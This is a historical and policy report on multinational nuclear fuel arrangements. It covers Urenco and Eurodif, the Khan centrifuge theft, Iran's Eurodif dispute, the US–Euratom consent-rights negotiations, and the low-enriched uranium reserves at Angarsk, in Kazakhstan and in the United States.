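Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started work in 1972 at FDO, an engineering firm in Amsterdam that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at Almelo helping to translate German centrifuge documents into Dutch. India had tested a nuclear explosive that May, and Khan offered his services to the Pakistani government. His behaviour made colleagues suspicious, and in October 1975 FDO moved him to less sensitive duties. He left for Pakistan that December, having copied centrifuge designs and collected the names of companies that supplied the parts.

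Sharing made the loss worse because the partnership had brought the German documents to the Netherlands. A spy in a purely Dutch programme would have found only Dutch designs. But the basic failure was lax security at a contractor, which could have happened in a national programme too.

The Joint Committee could veto official transfers of technology, but this did not prevent theft. Safeguards didn't help either, since Khan took information rather than uranium. The three governments had lost control over who could use the designs and had no way to regain it. In 1983, a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison for attempted espionage. An appeal court overturned the conviction two years later because the authorities had not properly served the summons.

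Pakistan used the stolen designs to help build an enrichment plant, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) reports that Iraqi agents stole Urenco technology as well, and that the three governments have since improved their protection of the company's secrets.

Urenco therefore gave its members access to fuel and a successful export business, but it did badly at confining the technology, which reached several of the countries that other governments most wanted to keep it from.

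### One plant in France

Eurodif began as a study group set up by the French atomic energy authority. A diffusion plant is economical only if it is very large, so France needed partners who would invest and promise to buy the output. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany withdrew in May 1973 in favour of Urenco. The remaining members formed a company that year, and in 1974 it decided to build a plant at Tricastin in southern France.

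Sweden then dropped out, and Iran took over its 10% in 1975. Iran held this stake indirectly. It owned 40% of a French–Iranian company, Sofidif, which owned 25% of Eurodif. The Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* gives the shares as of 1977, and SIPRI gives those of the early 1980s. With Sofidif's stake divided between its two owners, they were:

| | 1977 | Early 1980s |
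|---|---|---|
| France | 43% | 50.3% |
| Italy | 25% | 17.5% |
| Belgium | 11% | 11.1% |
| Spain | 11% | 11.1% |
| Iran | 10% | 10% |

A shareholder had to take and pay for its portion of the enriched uranium whether or not it had reactors to use it. Italy built fewer reactors than it had planned and tried to get out of its commitment. As partners' needs shrank, France's share grew, and the company became less multinational.

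France ran the plant under French law and kept the design of the barriers to itself. Eurodif confined sensitive technology better than Urenco did, because its foreign shareholders had no access to anything sensitive they could steal or pass on. But this also left shareholders unable to judge the new technology they could vote on, so they had to trust France's own confidential assessment of the risks. This mattered a good deal once diffusion became too expensive to compete with centrifuges.

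France eventually turned to Urenco's technology. In 2003 Areva, the state-owned company that ran Eurodif, agreed to buy half of the company that makes Urenco's centrifuges. France and the three Urenco governments signed a treaty that extended the Almelo rules on protecting the technology to the new partnership.

### Iran's loan and the fuel it never received

Iran's 10% stake in Eurodif entitled it to 10% of the enriched uranium. Eurodif's Tricastin plant had a nominal capacity of 10.8 million SWU a year, so Iran's share would have supplied about six large reactors. In return, Iran agreed in February 1975 to lend the French atomic energy authority $1 billion, and the French state guaranteed repayment. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million in advance for enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

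In the French account, given by the Court of Cassation in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989), the dispute began with the Iranian revolution. Early in 1979 Iran stopped telling Eurodif how much enrichment it needed and suspended its payments. In June the new government gave notice that it was abandoning the nuclear programme and would take no more enriched uranium. Eurodif and Sofidif claimed compensation for the broken contracts. They also persuaded a Paris court to freeze about nine billion francs that the French authority and the French state owed Iran on the loan.

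Iran argued that a court could not freeze the money because it belonged to a sovereign state. The case went through the French courts for a decade. In 1989 France's highest civil court upheld the freeze, on the grounds that Iran had lent the money for a commercial project and the companies' claims arose from the same project.

The two sides settled at the end of 1991. Iran got back $1.6 billion, which covered the loan and interest, and the French companies received compensation, partly from an export insurer. By then Iran had changed its mind about nuclear power and wanted the enriched uranium it had ordered. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Iran was also under Western sanctions. It kept its indirect stake in Eurodif but never received any enriched uranium from it.

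Iran emphasizes this refusal in its account. It had paid for part of the plant and still owned shares in it, but the host government could withhold its enriched uranium. Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as proof that foreign supply is unreliable and that the country needs its own enrichment.

Iran broke the contract first, and the refusal did not shut down any power station, because Iran's first power reactor supplied no electricity until 2011. The dates also count against the idea that the refusal caused Iran's enrichment programme, since Khan's network offered Iran centrifuge technology in 1987, four years before the settlement. *Navigating a New Era for Nuclear Energy in the Middle East* (Albalawi, 2026) lists political leverage and a hedge against security threats, alongside supply worries, as reasons states in the region have wanted enrichment.

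But Iran's complaint about the structure of Eurodif is fair. If the Netherlands had fallen out with its partners in Urenco, it would still have had a plant on its own territory and engineers who knew how to run it. Iran had a contract and had to defend its money in French courts. Any other shareholder without the technology would have been in the same position if its relations with France had broken down.

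*Peaceful uses of nuclear energy in the Middle East* (Franceschini and Müller, 2011) describes Eurodif partners as having "drawing rights" on the product. Franceschini and Müller consider this the safer model for non-proliferation, but unattractive to countries that want to learn the technology. The 2005 expert group thought Urenco's model suited partners that already had their own know-how, while Eurodif's suited those that did not. This seems right for confining the technology. But the countries without know-how would also be hurt most by losing their supplier, and the group's advice would give them the weakest guarantee of supply.

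### Talks about the whole world's fuel, 1977–1980

Governments also sought rules that would apply everywhere. India had made its 1974 explosive with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The oil crisis had led many countries to plan large nuclear programmes, and some expected to reprocess their used fuel and run reactors on the plutonium. The IAEA studied regional reprocessing centres from 1975 to 1977 and found them technically sound, but warned that the host country might obstruct its partners.

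American strategy papers held by the National Security Archive show that the United States, the largest supplier, wanted countries to get new supplies only if they accepted inspection of all their nuclear material, not just the imported part. It also wanted them to use plutonium only in limited programmes, mainly for advanced reactors, and to put the surplus in international storage. A 1978 US law made full inspection a condition of American exports.

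Many buyers thought suppliers were changing the bargain after it had been made. A conference paper published by IAI (1979), an Italian foreign policy institute, complained that suppliers now withheld enrichment and reprocessing technology even from countries that accepted full inspection. It also objected to a ban on civil plutonium in countries without nuclear weapons while the nuclear-weapon states kept making plutonium for bombs.

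The United States called the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE) in October 1977 to look for common ground. Sixty-six countries eventually took part, and eight working groups held 134 meetings, according to Skjoldebrand's *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation*. Iran, France and West Germany jointly chaired the group on enrichment. The organisers had agreed from the start that this would be a technical study and not a negotiation, so the results were not binding.

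Engineers did not find the hoped-for way to make and use reactor fuel that would be much harder to turn into weapons. The study concluded in February 1980 that no type of fuel cycle was inherently better than the others for non-proliferation, and that technical measures could not make up for weak international rules. The working groups presented their reports without formal dissent, which was easier because the reports contained no policy recommendations. The groups supported both assured supply and less proliferation, but did not settle what a buyer would have to give up in return for assured supply.

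### Plutonium storage and assured supply, 1978–1987

The IAEA took up the two unresolved subjects separately. An expert group on international plutonium storage first met in December 1978. The IAEA's Statute already allowed the agency to hold surplus plutonium, and in 1977 an IAEA paper had suggested a system to regulate the plutonium's release for both export and domestic use. Under that system, a country that separated plutonium from its own used fuel would have to meet international rules before taking it out of storage.

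The group worked on a single plan for about three years. In early 1982, some developing countries proposed a less restrictive plan, and three other countries responded with one stricter than the original. According to *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage* (de Montmollin, 1983), the group sent all three plans to the IAEA's governing board without recommending any of them. The board never adopted one. The members had agreed fairly easily that storing plutonium was a good idea, but control over its release would have given the agency a say in how countries used their own plutonium.

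In June 1980, the IAEA's board created the Committee on Assurances of Supply to address the buyers' main concern. The committee was asked to find ways to make supplies of nuclear material, equipment, technology and services more predictable, in line with "mutually acceptable" non-proliferation conditions. About 50 countries attended, and they tried to decide everything by consensus.

The United Nations' *Preparation of the Conference* (1982) describes the committee's work up to that June. One working group was drafting principles for nuclear trade. Another was working from a Yugoslav paper to design an emergency mechanism for countries whose supply had failed, and the IAEA's staff had described four possible versions. The committee also planned to discuss how governments might revise existing agreements, a contentious subject now that suppliers were asking for new conditions. It reported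 good prospects for agreement on the principles.

The committee ended its work in 1987 without an agreement. A United Nations conference on peaceful nuclear cooperation, seven years in preparation, also failed to reach conclusions that year. The 2005 expert group thought all these efforts failed mainly because governments could not agree on what commitments a country should make to qualify. Suppliers wanted firm non-proliferation promises before they guaranteed anything. Buyers, especially those that planned to use plutonium, feared that suppliers would accept the promises and still cut them off.

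The talks had also become less urgent by then. *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* (Krass, 1983) describes a deep recession in the nuclear industry that left many countries with more enrichment capacity than they could use. Reactor orders and plans for reprocessing had slowed. Buyers could usually find another seller, so they had little reason to accept new restrictions in exchange for an emergency supply, and suppliers had little reason to fund one.

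## The dispute with the United States over consent rights, 1978–1996

The 1978 US law that made full inspection a condition of American nuclear exports also affected countries that already accepted inspectors. It required buyers of American nuclear material to get Washington's permission before they reprocessed it, enriched it or passed it to another country. This requirement, called a consent right, stays with the material no matter who later owns it.

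Euratom objected, because the United States had given up any say over European reprocessing in 1958.

### What Congress demanded

The U.S. Congress passed the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. Under the act, which became law on 10 March, regulators could license a nuclear export only if the buyer accepted American consent rights over reprocessing and transfers to other countries. Enrichment after export also needed American approval, unless an agreement already provided for it. New agreements had to give the United States a say over where buyers stored plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The president had to start renegotiating existing agreements immediately and seek the new terms for material already delivered.

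Under the Act, officials considering a request to reprocess fuel in a new plant had to make "timely warning" their main concern, meaning that the United States would learn of a diversion well before the country could make a nuclear explosive. For plants that had reprocessed power reactor fuel before the Act, officials only had to try to secure comparable conditions, so the established European plants faced a looser standard.

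In return, Congress also proposed to guarantee buyers a supply of fuel. It told the president to seek an international nuclear fuel authority and to propose an interim stockpile of LEU, enough to run about a hundred large reactors for a year. Countries without nuclear weapons would qualify only if they built no new enrichment or reprocessing plants of their own. The authority was never created, but buyers still faced the restrictions.

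### Why the old agreement did not fit

Euratom's existing agreement ran until the end of 1995. It already required American permission for exports from the Community, but not for reprocessing. Congress was therefore asking Euratom to give up its right to reprocess without American permission nearly 18 years before the agreement expired.

The Act also threatened free movement inside the Community. A German power company could send used fuel to France for reprocessing much as it could move fuel within Germany. If every member state had counted as a separate buyer, each border crossing would have needed American approval. GAO's *Proposed U.S.-EURATOM Agreement* (1996), a review by Congress's auditors, explains that the United States avoided this by treating Euratom as a single party, so that movements between members were not "retransfers". But if the United States had held a consent right over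 reprocessing, the German fuel could have entered France freely and still have needed American approval before the French plant could reprocess it.

### Canada's embargo

Canada, whose reactor had made India's plutonium, acted before the United States. At the start of 1977 it stopped uranium shipments to the Community until Euratom accepted stricter conditions. The embargo lasted about a year.

Euratom and Canada settled on 16 January 1978 in an exchange of letters, Euratom's *Amendment to the Agreement of 6 October 1959* (1978). Euratom promised to notify Canada before reprocessing Canadian material delivered since 20 December 1974, enriching it beyond 20%, or storing the resulting plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The notice had to state the quantities, the plant and the intended use. The two sides would then consult, but Canada did not get a veto. The letters expressly allowed reprocessing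 in existing and planned European plants, though Canada limited new supplies broadly to the Community's current needs. The terms were interim, and the two sides planned to renegotiate them after the international fuel cycle study that had begun in 1977.

Canada did less than the United States to respect free movement within the common market in nuclear material, and its uranium moved under different rules in different member states. The uranium could go freely to the seven members covered by the 1973 agreement with the IAEA. France could enrich or reprocess it for others but could not keep it for its own use until France's agreement with the IAEA came into force in 1981. Canada would treat any transfer that broke these rules as a breach by Euratom as a whole.

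### The halt of 1978 and the yearly waivers

The American Act allowed exports to continue for 30 days under agreements that lacked the new consent rights, and for another 23 months if the partner agreed to negotiate. Euratom had not agreed when the 30 days ended on 9 April 1978, so American exports to the Community stopped. The Community agreed to talks that summer, and exports resumed.

Reagan's *Executive Order 12295* (1981) and its accompanying letter list three rounds of talks, in November 1978, September 1979 and April 1980. The talks clarified the issues but produced no agreement, and the 23 months had run out by the last round. The Act let the president extend cooperation for a year at a time if ending it would seriously harm non-proliferation or American security. Carter's *Executive Order 12193* (1980) was the first such extension and lasted until 10 March 1981.

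The waivers became routine. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 12903* (1994) lists fourteen earlier ones, and a sixteenth followed in 1995. Only a "group of nations" such as Euratom could receive this kind of extension, so a single country such as Japan could not. According to Kerr and Nikitin's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026), Japan made the first request under the new procedure in August 1978, when it asked for permission to send used fuel to Britain for reprocessing. The United States approved it, and similar requests followed until 1988. European plants therefore still needed American consent for some of their foreign business, even though Euratom had not accepted such a requirement for the Community's own fuel.

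### The agreement of 1996

Waivers could not extend the existing agreement, which was about to expire. The Community's governments approved negotiating instructions in December 1991, and formal talks began in March 1992. The European Commission's *Commission Communication to the Council Concerning the Conclusion of an Agreement* (1995) describes fifteen negotiating sessions. Early in 1994 the Commission asked Warren Christopher, the US secretary of state, to waive the disputed requirements in the new agreement. He refused that June but promised flexibility.

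The solution was for the United States to give its consent in advance, for the life of the agreement. It had done this on a smaller scale for Sweden, Norway and Finland in the mid-1980s, and more broadly for Japan in 1988. The main terms are in Euratom's *Agreement for cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (1996):

| Activity with American material | Rule inside the Community |
|---|---|
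| Enrichment up to 20% | Allowed |
| Enrichment beyond 20% | Needs written conditions agreed by both sides |
| Reprocessing | Allowed in listed plants |
| Storage of separated plutonium | Allowed in listed stores with adequate physical protection |
| Export of LEU | Allowed to countries on an agreed list |

The first list of reprocessing plants had two in France and two in Britain. Euratom can add another by sending the United States a notice that describes the plant and confirms its safeguards and protection. The United States must acknowledge the notice within 30 days, and may state only that it has received the notice.

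Only the US president can suspend the country's consent to reprocessing, and only on objective evidence of a serious threat to security or a significant increase in the risk of proliferation. The examples include a member without nuclear weapons exploding a nuclear device, a member leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a war that threatens the protection of the plants. Disagreement over whether Europe should use plutonium is not a valid reason.

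Clinton approved the text on 1 November 1995 in *Presidential Determination No. 96–4* (Federal Register, 1995). The two sides signed six days later, and he sent it to Congress on 29 November. Congress had 90 days of session to object, so the new agreement could not take effect before the old one expired at midnight on 31 December. The gap lasted until 12 April 1996 and halted shipments of American material to the Community from the United States and Japan. The Commission had predicted that a short lapse would do little damage, but that a lapse of many years could put at risk European business worth up to 10 billion ECU (the forerunner of the euro).

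The agreement's initial 30-year term ended in April 2026. Kerr and Nikitin list it as renewing automatically in five-year periods. Either side can end it at the end of a period by giving six months' notice. According to the Heritage Foundation (2025), President Trump has ordered the State Department to renegotiate nuclear agreements that expire within a decade, partly because short extensions are bad for business.

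### Following uranium by its origin

Material that carries a supplier's conditions is called "obligated". Nobody can follow individual atoms through an enrichment plant, so governments attach obligations to quantities in the accounts. The 1996 agreement names three principles for doing so. Fungibility means that equal quantities of the same kind of material are interchangeable. Equivalence allows one quantity to replace another of the same quality. Proportionality divides the obligations on a mixture in proportion to what went into it.

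The same material can also carry obligations to more than one country. If Canadian uranium goes to the United States for enrichment and then to Europe, both countries' conditions apply to all of it. The Canadian settlement calls this "double labelling" and acknowledges that it causes administrative problems.

Suppose a European fabricator makes a reactor's yearly fuel from 24 tonnes of LEU, mixed from three lots. The reactor is European, and the used fuel contains 240 kg of plutonium. The quantities are only an illustration:

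| Lot | LEU | Conditions attached | Share of the plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian uranium enriched in the United States | 6 tonnes | Canadian and American | 60 kg |
| Canadian uranium enriched in France | 6 tonnes | Canadian | 60 kg |
| Uranium without such conditions, enriched in France | 12 tonnes | None | 120 kg |

Canada's conditions cover 120 kg of the 240 kg of plutonium. America's conditions cover 60 kg of that same 120 kg, so the obligated total is 120 kg. If the reactor itself had come from the United States under the 1996 agreement, the American conditions would have covered all 240 kg.

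If the company wants to reprocess this fuel, the 1978 Canadian terms require Euratom to notify Canada about half of it. Under the 1996 agreement, the company can reprocess the American quarter in any listed plant. If the United States had insisted on approving each request, that quarter could have held up the whole batch, unless the company could move the American obligation to equivalent fuel that it didn't plan to reprocess.

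The 1996 agreement also provides for swapping obligations between countries. Two companies can exchange the obligations on equal quantities of material instead of shipping it across the Atlantic. This saves money and reduces transport risks, but the supplier then controls a quantity in the accounts, which may not be the uranium it sold.

The United States also had limited knowledge of where this material was. The Community held an average of 341 tonnes of plutonium in 1994, of which 106 tonnes, or about 31%, was under American obligations. GAO warned that the US tracking system might have the wrong location for exported material. Under a planned arrangement, Euratom would report a yearly total, but not the amount in each country or plant. The United States would still have relied on European and IAEA inspectors to notice if any material went missing.

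### Whether consent rights restrain plutonium

The American case for consent rights starts from the limits of inspection. Inspectors can report a diversion, but a country with a store of separated plutonium may need very little time to build a weapon. A consent right lets the supplier object before anyone separates the plutonium. A general rule is also easier to defend than a judgement about which allies deserve trust. Clinton's *Message to the Congress Transmitting the EURATOM-United States Nuclear Energy Cooperation Agreement* (1995) presents the controls as a shared norm for nuclear trade rather than a sign that either side distrusts the other.

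This argument for consent rights applied less strongly to Euratom than to most buyers, because the listed reprocessing plants were in France and Britain, which already had nuclear weapons. But the plutonium could still go back to customers in other countries, and exempting Europe would have made it harder for the United States to refuse other buyers an exemption.

Europeans objected mainly to the uncertainty. A reprocessing plant needs contracts that last for decades, and a supplier that approves each batch separately can start refusing after the customer has paid for the plant. Congress could also change the law at any time. GAO found that delays in approving individual requests had increased European fears. Some Europeans concluded that consent rights defeat their own purpose by pushing buyers to build their own enrichment plants.

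The dates only partly support that last argument. Europeans founded Urenco and Eurodif before the 1978 Act, so it can't have led to their creation. But the two companies gave Europe an alternative to American enrichment, and by 1995 the European Commission could tell member governments that the Community no longer depended on the United States. A halt in American exports was much less frightening than it would have been in 1960. The dispute probably made the European plants more valuable to their owners.

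### Who prevailed

Both sides claimed success. Clinton told Congress that the agreement would "substantially upgrade" American controls, while the Commission told its governments that the American consent was irrevocable in practice. Both descriptions are defensible. The United States gained consent rights that it had lacked since 1958 and the power to suspend its consent. Its control over exports from the Community would survive the end of the agreement. Europe kept its reprocessing industry and gained easier exports of American-obligated LEU.

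Europe did better in practice. GAO found it "difficult to envision" events serious enough to trigger a suspension. The words "consent" and "approval" did not appear in the text, so its auditors had to look for American consent in phrases such as "may be carried out". They concluded that this met the law's requirements, although in 1988 they had advised Congress that the advance consents for Japan did not. Congress had expected officials to consider each request separately, and a single 30-year approval that includes plants not yet built leaves them much less to decide.

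Community ownership did little to bring about this result. American conditions depended on where the material came from and how Europeans used it. They applied equally to natural uranium, which the Community has never owned, and Euratom's title to the enriched uranium did not cancel them. Japan, whose nuclear material had no international owner, obtained broad advance consent eight years before Euratom did.

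Member states gained more by bargaining as one bloc than they would have separately. It gave Euratom access to the yearly waivers, which postponed American control over its reprocessing for about 18 years, and it kept movements between member states outside the American rules on retransfer. The 1996 agreement also replaced the separate agreements that Austria, Finland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden had with the United States, and the Commission considered the new terms better for them.

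This also meant that members shared one another's risks. In 1978 the halt applied to the whole Community, including any government that would have been willing to negotiate sooner. Under the 1996 agreement, a suspension must still cover the whole Community's reprocessing. If one member without nuclear weapons tested a bomb, the United States could withdraw its consent for plants in all the others.

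## The fuel reserves in Kazakhstan, Russia and the United States, 2003–2019

By 1996 Euratom's members had their own enrichment plants and had settled their dispute with the United States. Countries with one or two reactors and no enrichment plant still depended on foreign sellers and had gained nothing from the supply talks of the 1980s. Between 2005 and 2019 the United States, Russia and the IAEA each set aside low-enriched uranium for such countries. The debate had started with a much more ambitious proposal, to end purely national control of enrichment.

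### From shared plants to stored fuel

In February 2003 IAEA inspectors visited an enrichment plant that Iran had been building in secret at Natanz. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, thought the problem went beyond Iran. In *Towards a Safer World*, ElBaradei (2003) called for a system of collective security that did not rely on nuclear deterrence. According to U.N. Wire, he suggested at the UN General Assembly that enrichment and reprocessing in civil programmes be restricted to plants under multilateral control. In the IAEA's bulletin he added that countries using the fuel would need suitable guarantees of supply.

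The expert group that reported to the IAEA in 2005 suggested five steps, starting with the easiest. Governments could strengthen ordinary long-term contracts, add supply guarantees backed by the IAEA, persuade owners to turn national plants into shared ones, and build new plants jointly. If nuclear power expanded greatly, governments could put the whole fuel cycle under stronger shared arrangements. The group warned that making shared plants compulsory would change the scope of Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which protects the right to peaceful nuclear energy.

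Most of the effort went into guarantees. Harvey, in *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk*, counts about a dozen proposals made after Iran's plant became known, several of the main ones in 2006. Six countries, including the United States, Russia and France, proposed that suppliers cover for one another if one stopped deliveries for political reasons. Britain suggested "enrichment bonds", under which supplier governments would promise in advance to allow exports, with the IAEA as guarantor. Germany wanted a new enrichment plant under IAEA control, on land outside any country's jurisdiction. Russia offered shares in an enrichment centre on its own territory. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation, offered $50 million towards a stock of LEU that the IAEA would own.

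A promise from suppliers costs little, but they would have to keep it during a political crisis, when they would be most tempted to break it. An international enrichment plant would give buyers more independence, but it would be expensive and take years to build. A stock of LEU is limited, but it already exists when a crisis begins. The IAEA later approved a British guarantee not to interrupt enrichment contracts.

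### The fear of losing the right to enrich

Many developing countries suspected, with some reason, that an offer of guaranteed fuel would become a demand to give up enrichment. Horner reports in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* that some early versions required recipients to forgo their own enrichment programmes. A 2007 British paper quoted by Harvey argued that fewer enrichment plants and more multinational control would lower the risk of proliferation.

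In May 2009 the Non-Aligned states, a large group of mainly African, Asian and South American countries, rejected attempts to discourage peaceful nuclear activities on the grounds of their "alleged 'sensitivity'". The countries promoting the reserves were keeping their own plants, or buying from close allies who had them. A guarantee that required only the buyers to give up a legal right would have made that inequality permanent.

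NTI's Corey Hinderstein replied that the more widely enrichment technology spreads, the more likely it is to reach a country that will misuse it. This is a good reason to want fewer enrichment plants, but it applies to existing plants too.

The suppliers dropped the condition that countries give up their right to enrich uranium, which would have contributed most directly to confining enrichment. The plan for the IAEA bank, which Horner quotes, lets countries receive low-enriched uranium without giving up their right to develop a "national fuel cycle". A country could therefore accept the guarantee and still build an enrichment plant, though the reserves could make doing so less attractive.

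Harvey thinks the sceptics were right about the promoters' aims. Countries such as the United States mainly wanted to reduce proliferation, and hoped a good offer would do this where a ban could not.

### The Russian reserve at Angarsk

Russia proposed its reserve in September 2007. It offered to keep 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk, in Siberia, and to pay for storage, security and safeguards. The IAEA's governing board discussed the plan in June 2009 without approving it. In November, Russia asked for a vote, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*.

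The plan passed on 27 November by 23 votes to 8. Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela voted against, while India, Kenya and Turkey abstained. Four of the opponents (Argentina, Brazil, Pakistan and South Africa) had themselves enriched uranium, so they had more reason to defend the right to enrich than to want a guarantee.

Russia and the IAEA signed an agreement on 29 March 2010. The IAEA valued the low-enriched uranium at about $250 million. Modern Power Systems reports that Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, announced on 1 December that all 120 tonnes were in storage.

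A country requests the LEU from the IAEA, not from Russia. The IAEA's director general decides whether the country qualifies and then calls on Russia to supply the material. Russia transfers the LEU to the IAEA, which passes ownership to the country. The country pays the market price, and the money goes towards refilling the reserve. The director general must keep the board informed but does not need its approval for each agreement.

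This procedure takes the choice of recipient away from the Russian government, and Russia's ambassador to the IAEA said at the time that "no one can interfere with this process". But the LEU is in Russia, and moving it requires Russian trains and officials. If Russia broke the agreement, the IAEA could protest but could not collect the material. The reserve is therefore most useful to a country whose dispute is with a different supplier.

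Harvey also noticed a possible loophole. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of exporting governments, bars its members from sending enriched uranium to most countries that do not accept inspection of all their nuclear material. Its rules cover transfers between states, so a transfer through the IAEA might fall outside them. Whether a country such as Pakistan could qualify would depend on how the supply agreements define a "non-nuclear-weapon state".

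The reserve shares its site with a separate scheme, the International Uranium Enrichment Centre. Russia and Kazakhstan founded the centre in 2007 as a company that sells enrichment services to its shareholders. By the early 2010s, Russian state companies held 70% of the shares, and state companies from Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Armenia held 10% each. Foreign shareholders don't get access to the centrifuge technology, so they depend on Russia much as Eurodif's foreign partners depended on France.

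### The IAEA bank in Kazakhstan

NTI offered $50 million on the condition that IAEA members contribute another $100 million within two years and that the IAEA's board approve the plan. NTI's money came from the investor Warren Buffett, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *IAEA approves NTI-supported fuel bank* (2010). NTI extended the deadline three times. Kuwait's pledge in March 2009 completed the matching sum, but the board did not approve the plan until December 2010.

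AsiaNews' *Nuclear fuel bank in Kazakh site under international control* (2015) lists the main contributions:

| Donor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| NTI | $50 million |
| United States | $49 million |
| European Union | Up to €25 million |
| Kuwait | $10 million |
| United Arab Emirates | $10 million |
| Norway | $5 million |

Supporters had a year before the vote to deal with objections raised over Angarsk. Some governments had complained that they had too little time to consider the Russian plan, so the United States lobbied early. The board's membership had also changed. On 3 December 2010, 28 members voted in favour and none against. Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia and Venezuela abstained, and Pakistan was absent.

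Of the eight countries that had opposed the Russian reserve, Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia were no longer on the board, and Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained this time. India, which had abstained before, voted in favour and said it wanted to take part as a supplier. It could not have been a customer, because it does not accept inspection of all its nuclear plants.

When the board voted, only Kazakhstan had shown interest in hosting the bank, and it made a formal offer in July 2011. It mines more uranium than any other country and gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s. Its Ulba Metallurgical Plant, in the eastern city of Oskemen (also called Ust-Kamenogorsk), had handled nuclear material for more than 60 years.

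The negotiations took another four years. In 2015 the board approved an agreement with Kazakhstan and another with Russia on moving the LEU across Russian territory, according to the IAEA. The agency also made a transit agreement with China. The IAEA owns and controls the LEU, the plant operates the store, and Kazakhstan's laws govern safety and security there.

The store opened in August 2017, and the agency signed contracts for the LEU in 2018. On 17 October 2019 the French company Orano delivered 32 cylinders, which had travelled by truck, ship and train for more than four weeks. Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state uranium company, delivered another 28 on 10 December. Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* explains that the second delivery was Kazakh uranium enriched at a Russian plant. The IAEA expected the donors' money to cover the bank's costs until 2036.

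The bank received its first delivery 13 years after NTI's pledge. The IAEA still relied on a Russian plant for nearly half of the bank's stock, because so few companies offer uranium enrichment.

### What the 90 tonnes refers to

The IAEA bank holds 90 tonnes, but descriptions differ on whether this is the weight of the uranium or of the uranium hexafluoride that contains it. The difference affects how much fuel the bank can provide, because about a third of the weight of uranium hexafluoride is fluorine. The IAEA's page about the bank describes 90 tonnes of "low enriched uranium hexafluoride", but it also mentions 60 full cylinders of the standard 30B type, so the weight can be checked against their capacity.

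A 30B cylinder can hold at most 2,277 kg of uranium hexafluoride, of which 67.6% is uranium:

2,277 kg × 0.676 = 1,539 kg of uranium per cylinder

60 × 1,539 kg = about 92 tonnes of uranium

The bank's 90 tonnes must be the weight of the uranium alone, because 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride would fill only 40 cylinders, fewer than the bank holds. The uranium hexafluoride weighs about 133 tonnes.

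The Russian figure is probably a weight of uranium too. Harvey equates the 120 tonnes with two full loads for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, and the IAEA's staff estimated in 2010 that a full load is 60 to 80 tonnes of LEU. If the 120 tonnes were uranium hexafluoride, they would contain only 81 tonnes of uranium, little more than one load.

### The American Assured Fuel Supply

The American reserve began as weapons material. In 1996 the US government decided to make about 200 tonnes of surplus HEU unusable for weapons by blending it down to LEU, according to the Department of Energy (2011). In 2005 Samuel Bodman, the energy secretary, set aside 17.4 tonnes of surplus HEU to make a fuel reserve for foreign countries. Blending down this HEU contributed to confinement whether or not anyone bought the fuel, but the government could have done so without creating a reserve.

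The 17.4 tonnes of HEU were to yield about 290 tonnes of LEU. The department planned to use about 60 tonnes to pay for the processing and keep the other 230, as it explained in the Federal Register (2011). It started accepting requests in August 2011, when the blending was almost complete. Westinghouse, a reactor and fuel company, stores the LEU at its site in Columbia, South Carolina.

When Congress voted money for the IAEA bank, it reasoned that foreign buyers would have another source of fuel, and asked the department to let American companies buy from the national reserve too. The reserve therefore serves domestic power stations as well as foreign ones.

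A foreign power company must apply for fuel from the American reserve through an American supplier. A committee within the Energy Department reviews the request and advises the energy secretary. For a foreign sale, the department must also get the State Department's agreement and consult the Commerce and Defense departments. The supplier then needs an export licence. A country that lost its fuel supply because of a dispute with the United States would therefore need the US government's approval to get a replacement from this reserve.

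In 2023 Congress ordered the Department of Energy to refill and expand the reserve and to merge it with another programme, the Uranium Reserve. The U.S. Code requires the uranium to come from the United States or, if that is impractical, from allies and partners. The application procedure was still in place in 2024. The department's *Supporting Statement for the Extension of Collection of Information* (2024) recorded a single application, which had been withdrawn.

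The United States banned imports of Russian LEU that August but allowed waivers until the end of 2027 for buyers with no "alternative viable source". The Department of Energy's *Instructions for Requesting a Waiver from the Secretary of Energy* (2024) does not count the American reserve as such a source. A power company can therefore ask to import Russian LEU without first trying to buy from the reserve.

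The size of the American market helps explain that decision. According to GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), the country's 96 large reactors need about 2,000 tonnes of LEU a year, so the reserve's 230 tonnes would last them six weeks. The reserve can help one or two power companies through a delay but could not replace a major supplier.

### Who may draw on the reserves

All three reserves are meant for emergencies and charge roughly what the LEU is worth. Their published rules differ mainly in who makes the decision:

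| | IAEA bank | Russian reserve | American reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Exceptional circumstances have interrupted supply to a power plant | Commercial supply has failed, and not because of the buyer's unpaid bills or safeguards record | Supply has failed in a way the normal market cannot fix |
| Other sources | The market, other governments and all other means have failed | Back-up to the commercial market | All other market options have failed |
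| Safeguards standing | Inspection of all nuclear material, no diversion of declared material, no safeguards issue before the IAEA board | State without nuclear weapons, all material accounted for, no safeguards issue before the board | "Good nonproliferation credentials" and a US export licence |
| Payment | Full cost of restocking | Market price | Market price |
| Decision | IAEA director general | IAEA director general | US energy secretary, with the State Department's agreement |
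| Must give up enrichment? | No | No | No such condition in the published rules |

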